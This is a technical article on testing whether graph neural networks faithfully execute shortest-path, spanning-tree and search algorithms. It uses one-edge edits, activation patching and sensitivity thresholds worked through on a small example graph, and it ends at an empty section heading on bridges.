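# Changing one edge to study how graph neural networks run shortest-path, spanning-tree and search algorithms

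## Graph networks that run algorithms, and why one edge is changed

A graph is a set of vertices with edges between them, and a graph neural network takes a graph as input and computes a vector of numbers for every vertex. Chemists use these networks to predict the properties of molecules. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained them to carry out textbook algorithms, such as finding the shortest routes from one vertex to all the others. This work is called neural algorithmic reasoning, and part of its appeal is that it could make networks more reliable. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, but a correct algorithm works on a graph of any size, so a network that had learned the algorithm itself should keep working on much larger graphs.

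A high score does not show that a network runs the intended algorithm. Different algorithms for the same problem return the same answers, as Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra do for shortest paths, and a network could reach those answers in yet another way. The network's internal values provide only limited evidence of how it does so. *FloydNet* (2026), a paper on a network for relational reasoning, presents internal values that line up with a known algorithm but adds that the match "does not by itself establish faithful execution".

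Changing the input and observing the effect is a more direct test. A one-edge edit changes the weight or presence of exactly one edge and keeps everything else fixed. Running the exact algorithm on the original and edited graphs gives the correct answer and every intermediate value for each. An experimenter therefore knows in advance what should change inside a network that runs the algorithm, and can check for it.

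### Message passing and three algorithms

These networks work by message passing. Each vertex has a vector, its state. In one step the network computes a message along every edge, using the state at the sending end and the edge's weight. It combines the messages that arrive at a vertex by taking their minimum, maximum or sum, entry by entry, and then computes the vertex's new state from its old state and the combined message. Small learned networks produce the messages and the new states. Every vertex uses the same ones, which is why a trained network accepts a graph of any size. In the version with a minimum, which Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, study, one layer is

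$$h_v^{(t)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{msg}}\big(h_u^{(t-1)},\, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(t)}$ is the state of vertex $v$ after step $t$, $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and the two functions $f$ are the learned ones. The set $N(v)$ includes $v$ itself, through a loop of weight zero, so that a vertex can keep the value it has. After $t$ steps a state can carry information from vertices up to $t$ edges away and no further.

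The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source vertex $s$ to every other vertex. It starts with 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else, and in each round it updates all the vertices at once:

$$d_v^{(t)} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(t-1)} + w_{uv}\big)$$

It also records which neighbour gave the minimum. That neighbour is the vertex's predecessor, the vertex before it on the shortest path. Following the predecessors back gives the whole route. The algorithm stops when a round changes nothing.

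The two formulas have the same shape. If the state is a single number, $f_{\text{msg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ returns the minimum, then the layer performs one round of Bellman-Ford. This similarity makes the algorithm easy for the network to express, but training doesn't necessarily find it, and most trained networks come with no guarantee that they implement it. Nerem and colleagues prove such a guarantee for training that uses a few well-chosen small graphs and penalises every non-zero parameter. A network that reaches the minimum of that loss implements Bellman-Ford exactly, and one that comes close implements it with a proportionally small error.

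Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the vertices. It begins with a tree that contains only the source, then adds one vertex at a time by choosing the lightest edge between a vertex in the tree and one outside it. The vertex in the tree becomes the new vertex's predecessor. Prim's algorithm therefore compares single edges, whereas Bellman-Ford compares whole routes.

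Breadth-first search ignores edge weights. It starts by marking the source as reached. In each round, it then marks every vertex that has a reached neighbour and records that neighbour as the vertex's predecessor.

The network's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its messages. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together, using graphs of 20 vertices, and tested them on graphs of 100. The network got 88.8% of the final shortest-path predecessors right with a maximum, 43.9% with a mean and 37.3% with a sum. (A maximum works as well as a minimum here because the network can flip the sign of its messages.) All three algorithms make a discrete choice among neighbours, and a maximum picks out one candidate, while a mean or a sum blends them.

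### Encoder, processor, decoder and hints

The same 2019 paper put the message-passing layer, called the processor, between two smaller parts, an encoder and a decoder. Much of the later work has kept this arrangement. The encoder turns the raw inputs, such as the edge weights and a mark on the source, into vectors. The processor then runs repeatedly with the same parameters, roughly once for each step of the algorithm. After each run, the decoder computes predictions from the states. To predict a predecessor, it scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score.

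A network trained only on final answers can reach them by any method. Hints restrict the method by adding training targets for intermediate steps. Each hint is a value recorded while the algorithm runs, such as the Bellman-Ford distances after round two, and serves as a target at the matching step. When Veličković and colleagues left out all intermediate targets, final accuracy on 100-vertex graphs fell from 88.8% to 78.8%. However, Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA-CLRS*, compared training with and without hints on six graph algorithms and found that hints did not improve results on all of them.

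Many networks also feed their predicted hints back in as inputs at the next step, as Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*. Information then passes between steps through both the states and the decoded hints, so anyone who intervenes on one has to account for the other.

### The CLRS benchmark

Most of this work trains and tests networks on a shared collection of tasks, *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022). It contains recorded runs of thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, whose four authors' initials give the benchmark its name. No task has a number as its final output, because networks represent numbers in different ways and their errors are hard to compare. For shortest paths, the output is each vertex's predecessor, and the distances appear only as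 hints. Prim's algorithm and breadth-first search also output one predecessor per vertex. Other tasks output labels, such as the bridges task described in *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026), a study of which neurons such networks use to run algorithms. In that task, the output for each edge is a yes or no for whether removing it would disconnect the graph.

The benchmark draws its graphs at random by the Erdős-Rényi method, which decides independently for each pair of vertices whether to join them. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the probability of an edge is 0.5 for most tasks and 0.2 for three tasks whose runs would otherwise be very long. Edge weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training graphs have 16 vertices, and so about 60 edges when the probability is 0.5, while test graphs have 64 vertices. Each vertex also has a position value between 0 and 1 that identifies it.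 If two vertices tie, the algorithm chooses the one with the smaller value.

The benchmark's standard networks pass messages between every pair of vertices, whether or not an edge joins them, and a flag on each pair marks the real edges. Removing an edge therefore changes some input values but deletes no messages. Minder and colleagues built a sparse version in which messages pass only along real edges, so removing an edge also removes its messages.

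Scores have risen quickly. On the 64-vertex test graphs, Ibarz and colleagues reached 97.4% on Bellman-Ford, 99.7% on breadth-first search and 86.4% on Prim in 2022. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that a 2025 network by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, which restricts vertex states to a discrete set, performs perfectly on several graph algorithms outside its training range. However, a high score does not show which method a network uses. The benchmark's creators remark that networks trained on hints usually fail to reproduce them perfectly and depart from the target algorithm in subtle ways.

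### The example graph

Every worked example uses the same small undirected graph. Its vertices are s, a, b, c and d, with s as the source, and it has six weighted edges: sa (2), sb (5), ac (4), bc (3), cd (1) and bd (6). All the numbers given for this graph are derived from the exact algorithms, not measured on a graph neural network.

In its first round, Bellman-Ford assigns distance 2 to a and distance 5 to b. In the second, c gets 6 through a, and d gets 11 through b. In the third, the distance to d drops to 7 through c, and after that nothing changes. Prim adds a, c, d and b in that order, producing a tree with the edges sa, ac, cd and bc.

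If the weight of sb is lowered from 5 to 2.5 and the other weights stay the same, the route to c through b has length 5.5, which is shorter than the route of length 6 through a. In the spanning tree, sb replaces ac.

| Vertex | Distance and predecessor, sb = 5 | Distance and predecessor, sb = 2.5 | Tree predecessor, sb = 5 | Tree predecessor, sb = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, from s | 2, from s | s | s |
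| b | 5, from s | 2.5, from s | c | s |
| c | 6, from a | 5.5, from b | a | b |
| d | 7, from c | 6.5, from c | c | c |

The edit changes three distances but only one shortest-path predecessor, the pointer at c. Since the benchmark scores predecessors, that pointer is the only visible effect on the shortest-path task. In the spanning tree, swapping one edge changes two pointers, because the edge bc stays in the tree but reverses direction. Breadth-first search ignores weights, so its answer doesn't change. For the search task, the same edit is therefore a control edit, meaning one with a known effect, here none. It shows how much a network's internals change when nothing should.

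A weight's tolerance is how far it can move before the answer changes, and the same edge can have different tolerances in the path problem and the tree problem. A network trained on the benchmark has only been trained on weights below 1, so the example graph suits it better with every weight divided by ten. Dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't change any predecessor.

### Patching, and why the pair should differ in one place

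Comparing the two runs shows where the states differ, but many of those differences may not affect the answer. Patching identifies the ones that do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for language models, which is to overwrite one internal value, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the output with the original. On the example graph, one would run the network on the edited graph and store its states, then run it on the original graph and, after step one, replace b's state with the stored one. In exact Bellman-Ford, this changes b's distance from 5 to 2.5. The next round then gives c the value 5.5 with predecessor b, although sb still weighs 5. If the network's answer for c also changes, the copied state carried enough of the difference between the runs to change it. Researchers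 usually measure the effect with a recovery score, the share of the output difference that the patch reproduces.

The replacement could also be zero, or an average over many inputs. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a real second input because, they argue, zeros and averages put a network in conditions that never occur in normal use. But on two tiny networks that researchers had compiled from known programs, using zeros recovered the right connections, while values from a second input did poorly. Their results depended heavily on which second input they chose, which is a good reason to choose it carefully.

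He and colleagues set every edge weight to zero and swapped the starting value of the source with that of all the other vertices. This suits their purpose, which is to find all the neurons that take part in computing shortest paths. But on the example graph it would change six weights and five starting values, so a difference in the state of c could come from any of those eleven inputs.

After a one-edge edit, any difference between the two runs must come from the edited edge, sb. Suppose the network makes no random choices and passes messages only along the graph's own edges. Before step one, the two runs differ only in the weight of sb. During step one, only the messages along sb can differ, so only s and b can end the step with different states. In step two, the differences can spread to the neighbours of s and b, which in this small graph means they can reach every vertex. Even a may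 end up with a different state, though its exact distance is 2 in both graphs from the first round onward. Bellman-Ford doesn't use such a difference at a, but the difference still traces back to sb. In the fully connected networks of the standard benchmark, the first step is the same, and from the second step on a difference can appear at any vertex, however large the graph.

The decoder in the 2019 network scores a predecessor using the edge's weight as well as the two nodes' states, so changing the weight of the edge between s and b can directly change the score for s as the predecessor of b, even if the states stay the same. The choice at c is between a and b, and neither of those two edges has changed, so a different choice there must result from a change in the states.

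Copying a state from one run to the other requires knowing which states correspond. In a language model, states can be matched by word position, so the fifth word of one sentence pairs with the fifth word of another. A graph's vertices have no such order, and two graphs drawn separately have no natural pairing of vertices. The edited graph is the original with one edge altered, so every vertex keeps its identity, and the state of c after step two in one run pairs with the state of c after step two in the other. He and colleagues keep the vertices and edges of their paired graphs identical for the same reason.

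The position values also have to stay the same. Ibarz and colleagues draw them at random for each training graph, and a script that drew new ones for the edited graph would change the input at every vertex as well as at the edge.

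## Finding the weight changes that alter shortest paths and spanning trees

Most small changes to an edge's weight don't change the correct answer. For instance, lowering sb from 5 to 4.5 in the example graph changes no predecessor on the shortest paths or in the spanning tree. To build a useful pair of graphs, an experimenter needs to know the edge's threshold, the weight at which the answer changes.

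Kaymakov and Malyshev (2024), in *Efficient Online Sensitivity Analysis For The Injective Bottleneck Path Problem*, state how far one edge's weight can change before the best solution changes, for any problem that asks for the solution with the smallest sum of edge weights. The weight of an edge in the best solution can rise by the best total without that edge minus the best total overall. The weight of an edge outside the best solution can fall by the best total with that edge minus the best total overall. In the example graph, the minimum spanning tree weighs 10 and the lightest spanning tree that contains sb weighs 11, so the weight of sb can fall by 1, to 4, before the tree changes.

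This rule requires solving the problem again for every edge. For spanning trees and shortest paths, all the thresholds can also be computed from a single solution.

### Spanning trees

Adding an edge to a spanning tree creates exactly one cycle, made of the new edge and the tree path between its ends. Two thresholds follow from these cycles:

- A non-tree edge enters the tree when its weight falls below that of the heaviest edge on the tree path between its ends.
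- A tree edge leaves the tree when its weight rises above that of the lightest non-tree edge whose cycle contains it.

Pettie (2014), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Minimum Spanning Trees in Sub-Inverse-Ackermann Time*, combines them in one formula. With $T$ for the tree and $C(e)$ for the tree path between the ends of a non-tree edge $e$, it is

$$\text{threshold}(e) = \begin{cases} \max_{f \in C(e)} w(f) & \text{if } e \notin T \\[4pt] \min_{f \notin T,\ e \in C(f)} w(f) & \text{if } e \in T \end{cases}$$

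If a tree edge is on no cycle, the minimum is infinite. Increasing the edge's weight can't remove it from the spanning tree, because the graph would be disconnected without it.

Both thresholds follow from the cycle property. If all weights are distinct, the heaviest edge on a cycle is never in the minimum spanning tree. Eppstein (2024) proves this in *Minimum spanning trees* by swapping edges. Suppose a spanning tree contains e, the heaviest edge of some cycle. Removing e splits the tree into two pieces. The rest of the cycle runs from one piece to the other, so at least one of its edges, f, joins them. Replacing e with f gives a lighter spanning tree, so the original tree was not the minimum.

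A spanning tree T is the minimum one exactly when every non-tree edge is heavier than every edge on the path in T between its endpoints. If some non-tree edge were lighter than an edge on that path, swapping the two would produce a lighter tree. Conversely, if every non-tree edge is the heaviest on the cycle it forms with its path, the cycle property excludes them all from the minimum spanning tree. That tree then contains only edges of T, and since all spanning trees of a graph have the same number of edges, it must be T.

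The test is a list of inequalities, each requiring a non-tree edge to weigh more than a tree edge on its path, meaning the tree path between the non-tree edge's endpoints. Lowering a non-tree edge's weight breaks an inequality once it drops below the weight of the heaviest edge on its path. Raising a tree edge's weight breaks one once it exceeds the weight of the lightest non-tree edge whose path contains that tree edge. Raising a non-tree edge's weight or lowering a tree edge's weight breaks none, so it never changes the tree.

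Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, prove that lowering a non-tree edge e past its threshold makes it replace exactly one tree edge, f, the heaviest on the tree path between e's endpoints. Their proof checks that each edge outside the new tree is heavier than every edge on its tree path. This holds for f, which is now the heaviest edge on the cycle it closes. It also holds for any other non-tree edge g whose old path avoided f, because that path is unchanged. If g's old path contained f, then g is heavier than f. Its new path goes around f through e and other edges of e's cycle, all lighter than f, so g is still heavier than every edge on its path.

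A similar argument covers a tree edge f whose weight rises past its threshold. Let g be the lightest non-tree edge whose cycle contains f. After g replaces f in the tree, f is the heaviest edge on its cycle. Every other non-tree edge whose cycle contained f is heavier than g, and so heavier than everything on the detour through g. Once a weight passes its threshold, moving it further doesn't change the tree, so lowering sb to 3.9 gives the same tree as lowering it to 0.1.

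Dong and Qin used this result to generate test pairs. They picked a non-tree edge, gave it a random weight between zero and its threshold, and checked each pair with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeps each one that doesn't create a cycle.

### From one swapped edge to several changed predecessors

Dong and Qin's networks label each edge as inside or outside the tree, so swapping one tree edge for another always changes two labels. In the CLRS benchmark, networks instead predict each vertex's predecessor in a tree rooted at s, and the number of predecessors that change varies from swap to swap.

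Removing an edge cuts off the part of the tree below it. The new edge reattaches that part, often at a different vertex. Predecessor pointers lead towards s, so every pointer on the path between the new attachment point and the old one must reverse. The rest of the cut-off part keeps its predecessors.

Lowering the weight of sb to 3.5 makes sb replace ac, just as lowering it to 2.5 does. The vertices b, c and d were connected to s through ac and are now connected through sb. The predecessor of b therefore becomes s and that of c becomes b, while d keeps c as its predecessor.

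This table lists every threshold for the spanning tree, derived from the exact algorithm.

| Edge and weight | In the tree? | Tree stays the same | Swap beyond the threshold | Changed predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sa, 2 | yes | up to 5 | sb replaces sa | a: s to c; b: c to s; c: a to b |
| ac, 4 | yes | up to 5 | sb replaces ac | b: c to s; c: a to b |
| bc, 3 | yes | up to 5 | sb replaces bc | b: c to s |
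| cd, 1 | yes | up to 6 | bd replaces cd | d: c to b |
| sb, 5 | no | down to 4 | sb replaces ac | b: c to s; c: a to b |
| bd, 6 | no | down to 3 | bd replaces bc | b: c to d |

Edits that change a single predecessor, such as lowering bd to 2.5, are easier to trace inside a network than edits that change several, such as raising sa to 5.5, which changes three. The larger edits are useful for testing whether a network reverses a whole chain of pointers consistently.

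### Shortest paths

The shortest-path task has one route per vertex, and a single edge can affect some routes and not others. Write $d(s,x)$ for the distance from s to x in the original graph. Lowering the weight of the edge between u and v to $w'$ offers x a new route, which goes from s to u, crosses the edge and continues from v. The vertex x switches to that route when

$$d(s,u) + w' + d(v,x) < d(s,x)$$

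The distances from the original graph are enough for this test, because a shortest route crosses the edited edge at most once and otherwise uses unchanged edges. A route through an undirected graph can cross the edge in either direction, so the test must be repeated with u and v exchanged. *Sensitivity Analysis for Shortest Path Problems and Maximum Capacity Path Problems* (Ramaswamy, Orlin and Chakravarty, 2001) includes both directions in its formula for a single destination. For sb and the destination c, crossing from s to b gives the condition 0 + w' + 3 < 6, so the shortest route to c switches to one through sb when that edge's weight falls below 3. Crossing from b to s would require 5 + w' + 6 < 6, which is impossible.

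Together, the predecessors form a shortest-path tree, which in the example graph consists of sa, sb, ac and cd. For an edge uv outside this tree, the threshold is the difference between the distances of u and v from s. Crossing the edge from u to v can shorten the distance to another vertex x only if it also shortens the distance to v, since $d(s,x)$ is never more than $d(s,v) + d(v,x)$. The threshold for bc is 6 − 5 = 1, and below that weight the predecessor of c changes from a to b. For bd it is 7 − 5 = 2, and below that the predecessor of d changes from c to b.

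Weights can't go below zero because the standard algorithms work on undirected graphs only if no weight is negative, according to a University of Illinois chapter on shortest paths. Some edges therefore have no lower threshold. For example, reducing the weight of edge ac to zero does not change any vertex's predecessor.

Raising an edge's weight matters only if the edge is in the shortest-path tree. Suppose the route to x crosses an edge e, and the weight of e rises from $w$ to $w'$. That route grows by the full increase, while routes that avoid e stay the same length. With $d_{-e}(s,x)$ for the distance when e is removed, x switches when

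$$d(s,x) + (w' - w) > d_{-e}(s,x)$$

The route to c through a has length 6, and the best route without ac has length 8. So the weight of ac can rise by 2, to 6, before c's predecessor changes from a to b.

### Why many distances change but few predecessors do

Edge sa lies on the routes to a, c and d. Raising its weight from 2 to 3 adds 1 to all three distances but changes no predecessor.

When an edge's weight is raised, a vertex can only switch to a predecessor whose route avoids that edge. If two candidates' routes both use the edge, both get longer by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. A candidate whose route avoids the edge doesn't get worse, so it gains on those that use it.

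The amount by which a neighbour x loses the comparison at y is its slack:

$$\text{slack}(x \to y) = d(s,x) + w_{xy} - d(s,y)$$

The weight of a tree edge can rise by the smallest slack among the edges that enter the part of the tree below it from outside before the tree changes. The rule for raising a spanning-tree edge has the same form, with weights in place of slacks. For sa, the entering edges are bc, with slack 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, and bd, with slack 5 + 6 − 7 = 4. So sa can rise by 2, which puts its threshold at 4. Above 4, c's predecessor becomes b. The shortest path to d then also runs through b, but d's predecessor is still c.

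If one slack is strictly the smallest, crossing the threshold changes exactly one predecessor. A larger edit can cross more thresholds. For example, if the weight of sa rises above 12, a's predecessor changes from s to c, because the route through b and c has length 12. In the spanning tree, an edge has only one threshold, but crossing it can change several predecessors at once.

Lowering the weight of an edge in the shortest-path tree shortens the distance to every vertex below it, which makes those vertices better candidate predecessors for their neighbours outside the subtree. This is why lowering sb reroutes c, even though sb is already in the tree. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that lowering an edge on the shortest path to a single destination never displaces that path. But the benchmark's task covers every vertex, and sb is on the shortest path to b but not on the original shortest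 path to c.

The full set of thresholds for the example graph, again derived from the exact algorithm, is as follows.

| Edge and weight | Predecessors that change as the weight falls | Predecessors that change as the weight rises |
|---|---|---|
| sa, 2 | none | above 4, c: a to b; above 12, a: s to c |
| sb, 5 | below 3, c: a to b | above 9, b: s to c |
| ac, 4 | none | above 6, c: a to b |
| bc, 3 | below 1, c: a to b | none |
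| cd, 1 | none | above 5, d: c to b |
| bd, 6 | below 2, d: c to b | none |

### Choosing the edge and its new weight

The two tables can be used to choose edits that change the answer to one task but not the other. Setting sb to 3.5 changes the spanning tree but no shortest-path predecessors, and only the distance to b changes. Setting sb to 2.5 changes both answers. Raising cd to 5.5 gives d a new shortest-path predecessor but leaves the spanning tree unchanged.

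Edits that change the answer to only one of the two tasks are particularly useful for studying a network trained on several algorithms at once, like the one Ibarz and colleagues built. The same edit then serves as a control for the other task. If a state inside the network changes by the same amount in both tasks, that change probably reflects the new weight and not the new answer.

How far an edit moves a weight past its threshold also matters. An edit that barely crosses the threshold leaves a small margin in the edited graph, and networks have trouble with small margins. Both graphs have the same margin if the new weight is as far past the threshold as the old weight was from it. For example, sb has weight 5 and a path threshold of 3, so the matching edit lowers its weight to 1. The route to c through a has length 6 in both graphs, while the route through b has length 8 in the original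 graph and 4 in the edited one. Matching the margins isn't always possible. The threshold for bc is 1, and even at weight zero the new route to c is shorter by only 1, compared with a margin of 2 in the original graph.

### Ties

At the threshold, two answers are equally good, and the choice between them depends on a tie-breaking rule instead of the weights. An edited weight should therefore be clearly above or below the threshold.

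The University of Illinois' *Minimum Spanning Trees* proves that the minimum spanning tree is unique if all weights are distinct. Even when some weights are equal, the tree is unique if every non-tree edge is strictly heavier than every edge on the tree path between its endpoints. If a non-tree edge instead has the same weight as the heaviest edge on that path, swapping the two gives a second minimum tree. The formulas in *Algorithms for Computing Set Tolerances* (Jäger and Panasenko, 2026) include this case. They assign such a non-tree edge an upward tolerance of zero, because any increase in its weight means the second tree is no longer minimum.

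Distinct weights don't guarantee unique shortest paths. Dong and Qin give the example 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, where four different weights form two routes of equal length. Equal weights also don't rule out a unique spanning tree. Lowering sb to 3 in the example graph gives it the same weight as bc, but the new spanning tree is unique because it contains both edges. However, c now has two shortest routes of length 6, one through a and one through b. A weight that works for the spanning-tree task can therefore be a poor choice for the path task.

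When ties do occur, the rule for breaking them must be the same in both graphs. The benchmark's position values work as long as they stay fixed. The University of Illinois text compares the numbers assigned to the edges' endpoints, which a weight change doesn't affect. Eppstein suggests ordering edges of equal weight by their addresses in memory. That is consistent within one run, but if a program builds the edited graph as a new object, it may store the edges in a different order, and a tie could then break differently for reasons unrelated to the edit.

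Weights often tie when they are small whole numbers but almost never when they are random real numbers. Jäger and Panasenko note that problems with costs of only 0 or 1 typically have several best solutions.

Rounding can also break ties. Dividing the example graph's weights by ten, to fit the benchmark's range, turns the tie at sb = 3 into a comparison of 0.2 + 0.4 with 0.3 + 0.3. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the first sum is very slightly larger, so the algorithm chooses b. In single precision, which many neural networks use, the sums are equal. Calculating thresholds with whole numbers and dividing only at the end avoids the problem.

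### Computing every tolerance

Researchers in optimisation studied how weight changes alter shortest paths and spanning trees long before anyone trained neural networks on graph algorithms. Jäger and Panasenko trace one method for spanning trees to Chin and Houck (1977). It finds how much each edge's weight can rise without altering the tree, in time proportional to the square of the number of vertices. Ramaswamy and colleagues credit Shier and Witzgall (1980) with the first study of such questions for solutions that form trees.

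The standard result came from Robert Tarjan's *Sensitivity analysis of minimum spanning trees and shortest path trees* (1982). According to Pettie, Tarjan's algorithm finds all the spanning-tree tolerances of a graph with m edges and n vertices in $O(m\,\alpha(m,n))$ time. Here α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that, according to the University of Illinois text, it is best thought of as 4. Tarjan also showed how to convert the shortest-path version into the spanning-tree version in time proportional to the size of the graph.

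Later algorithms could be only slightly faster. Dixon, Rauch and Tarjan, in *Verification and Sensitivity Analysis of Minimum Spanning Trees in Linear Time*, gave a randomised algorithm that runs in linear time and a deterministic one that is provably optimal. According to Pettie, nobody has proved a better bound on the deterministic algorithm's running time than Tarjan's original one. Pettie's algorithm reduced the factor α to its logarithm, an improvement Pettie describes as "unlikely to have a devastating real-world impact". The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the tolerance problem is a simpler relative of the spanning-tree problem, whose exact difficulty is still unknown.

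Kaymakov and Malyshev consider the fastest algorithms hard to understand and offer a simpler one that takes $O(m \log n)$ time. They describe it for maximum spanning trees, but reversing the order of the weights adapts it to minimum ones. The minimum version finds the tree edges' thresholds by going through the non-tree edges from lightest to heaviest. For each one, it follows the tree path between the ends and uses the non-tree edge's weight as the threshold of every tree edge on the path that doesn't have one yet. It then merges those tree edges so that later searches skip them.

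On the example graph, the method starts with sb, whose weight is 5. The tree path between s and b consists of sa, ac and bc, so all three get the threshold 5. The method then takes bd, whose weight is 6. The tree path between b and d consists of bc and cd. Since bc already has a threshold, only cd gets 6. These are the values in the spanning-tree table.

For a shortest path to one destination, Ramaswamy and colleagues find the downward thresholds using only the distances from the source and the distances to the destination. The upward thresholds take slightly longer, and the total time is $O(m + K \log K)$, where K is the number of edges on the path. Their method relies on the fact that in an undirected graph, with suitable tie-breaking, every vertex has a shortest route to the source or the destination that avoids a given edge of the path. This can fail in directed graphs. Hershberger and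 Suri independently developed a method for the upward thresholds in 2001. They first claimed that it worked for directed graphs, but published a correction the next year.

Experiments on neural networks rarely need any of this speed. Solving the problem twice for each edge gives the same thresholds:

1. Remove the edge and solve again. If the edge was part of the solution, the increase in the total is how far its weight can rise.
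2. Restore the edge with weight zero and solve again. If the edge was outside the solution, the decrease in the total is its threshold.

Setting the weight of sb to zero lowers the spanning tree's weight from 10 to 6, which gives a threshold of 4. It lowers the distance to c from 6 to 3, which gives a threshold of 3. For shortest paths, a single run from s provides these differences for every vertex. Each difference shows the weight of sb at which a vertex's route changes, and comparing the predecessors just below and just above that threshold shows which pointers change.

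Finding the thresholds should take little computing time, judging by the timings that Jäger and Panasenko report. On a desktop computer, with graphs of 10 vertices and 45 edges, one spanning-tree calculation took about 0.02 milliseconds on average and one shortest-path calculation about 0.04. At that speed, two calculations for each of the 45 edges would take less than four milliseconds. The benchmark's 64-vertex test graphs have about 1,000 edges when the edge probability is 0.5. Even if each calculation took a millisecond, finding every threshold in such a graph would take about two seconds, and a thousand graphs would take just over half an hour.

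Unlike the faster specialised algorithms, recomputation can use the program that generated the network's training data, with the same tie-breaking rule and rounding, so its answers exactly match those the network was trained to predict. The specialised algorithms become worthwhile for graphs with many thousands of edges, where solving the whole problem again for each edge takes too long.

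## Adding and removing edges in search and connectivity tasks

Breadth-first search, depth-first search and finding bridges and articulation points ignore edge weights, so the smallest edit is to add or remove one edge. The experimenter doesn't have to calculate a threshold, but still has to know which answers an edit changes. The example graph has six edges that can be removed and four that can be added (sc, sd, ab and ad), so there are ten possible edits.

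### Breadth-first search

In the example graph, breadth-first search reaches a and b in the first round and c and d in the second. A vertex's depth is the round in which the search reaches it.

Adding sd moves d from depth 2 to depth 1 and changes its predecessor from b to s. No other vertex changes. Removing sb changes two vertices. The search now reaches b only through a and c, so b's depth rises from 1 to 3 and its predecessor changes from s to c, while d's depth also rises, from 2 to 3, and its predecessor changes from b to c.

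Breadth-first search finds shortest paths in a graph where every edge has length 1. The shortest-path test for a lighter edge therefore also applies to a new edge, with depths as the distances and 1 as the new edge's weight, so adding an edge changes depths only if its ends were at least two levels apart.

The depths of an edge's two ends differ by at most one. If the depths are equal, removing the edge changes nothing. If they differ by one, removing it changes depths only when the deeper end has no other neighbour in the level above.

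### Ties and vertex order

Vertex c has two equally good predecessors, a and b, because the search reaches both in the first round. Open Data Structures' *Graph Traversal* notes that breadth-first search can run differently depending on the order in which the program lists each vertex's neighbours. The benchmark breaks the tie by choosing the predecessor with the smaller position value, which is a when the vertices are in the order s, a, b, c, d.

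In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024) had to replace the benchmark's real-valued weights with 1, 2 and 3 to get shortest-path graphs with several correct answers. In breadth-first search, ties are normal. In a random graph with 16 vertices and an edge probability of 0.5, the source has seven or eight neighbours on average, and any other vertex has edges to about half of them. A typical vertex at depth 2 therefore has three or four equally good predecessors.

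An edit can change a label through the tie-breaking rule alone. Adding ad leaves d at depth 2, and b is still a correct predecessor, but a is now equally correct and comes earlier in the order, so d's label changes from b to a. A network has to compare position values to predict the new label, so this edit tests the tie-breaking rule and not the search. The order can also affect vertices away from the new edge. If d came before a and b, adding sd would also change c's predecessor to d.

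One way to avoid the problem is to choose edits whose affected vertices have only one possible predecessor in each graph, such as adding sd or removing sb. Another way is to compute the labels under many vertex orders, using the same order for both graphs each time. A change that appears under every order comes from the search itself. Adding ad, by contrast, changes d's label only when a comes before b.

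Kujawa and colleagues use a similar idea to train networks on several correct answers. They run an algorithm 20 times with random tie-breaking and record, for each pair of vertices, how often the first is the predecessor of the second.

### Depth-first search

Depth-first search follows one route as far as it can before turning back. In the University of Illinois' *Depth-First Search*, the search visits a vertex v by marking it and then checking its neighbours in order. If a neighbour is unmarked, v becomes its predecessor and the search visits it immediately. According to Minder and colleagues, the benchmark's search starts at the first vertex, so s has to come first in the vertex order.

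On the example graph, the search visits s, a, c, b and d, reaching each node from the one before it. If the edge ab is added, the search finds b before c when it is at a, so it visits s, a, b, c and d instead. This changes three of the four predecessors: that of b from c to a, that of c from a to b, and that of d from b to c.

All three changes come from the vertex order. The old tree is still a valid depth-first tree of the edited graph, because a search that went from a to c first would produce it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington state that in an undirected graph, every edge outside the depth-first tree joins a vertex to one of its ancestors or descendants. The edge ab satisfies this property because b is a descendant of a in the old tree. An added edge between two separate branches would violate it, so the tree would change under any vertex order.

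With a fixed order, three rules cover every edit:

- Removing an edge outside the tree changes nothing, because the search never used it to reach a new vertex.
- Removing a tree edge changes the predecessor of the vertex below it, and often other predecessors too.
- Adding an edge between u and v, where the search reaches u first, changes the tree only if v is still unmarked when the search at u comes to v in the order.

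Adding ad, for example, has no effect because the search at a tries c first and has already marked d by the time it checks ad. When a changed edge does alter the search, vertices reached before the first difference keep their predecessors, but any vertex reached later can get a different one. Removing sa, the first edge the search uses, changes all four predecessors, while removing bd, the last edge it uses, changes only d's.

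Testing whether a changed answer is still valid is harder in depth-first search than in breadth-first search, because the predecessors depend on each other. Kujawa and colleagues give the example of a triangle, where the root is the predecessor of each other vertex in half of the possible runs, but never of both in the same run. When they chose the most frequent predecessor for each vertex in 16-vertex graphs, they got no valid trees, even though the frequencies came from the algorithm itself. An experimenter therefore has to check the whole tree. In a connected undirected graph, every edge outside the tree must join an ancestor and a descendant.

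Many networks also perform poorly on depth-first search. On graphs of 80 vertices, the network that He and colleagues trained on seven tasks scored 98.3% on breadth-first search but only 36.4% on depth-first search. Its depth-first score was 70.7% on graphs of 16 vertices, so small graphs and edits that change a single predecessor are more practical.

### Bridges and articulation points

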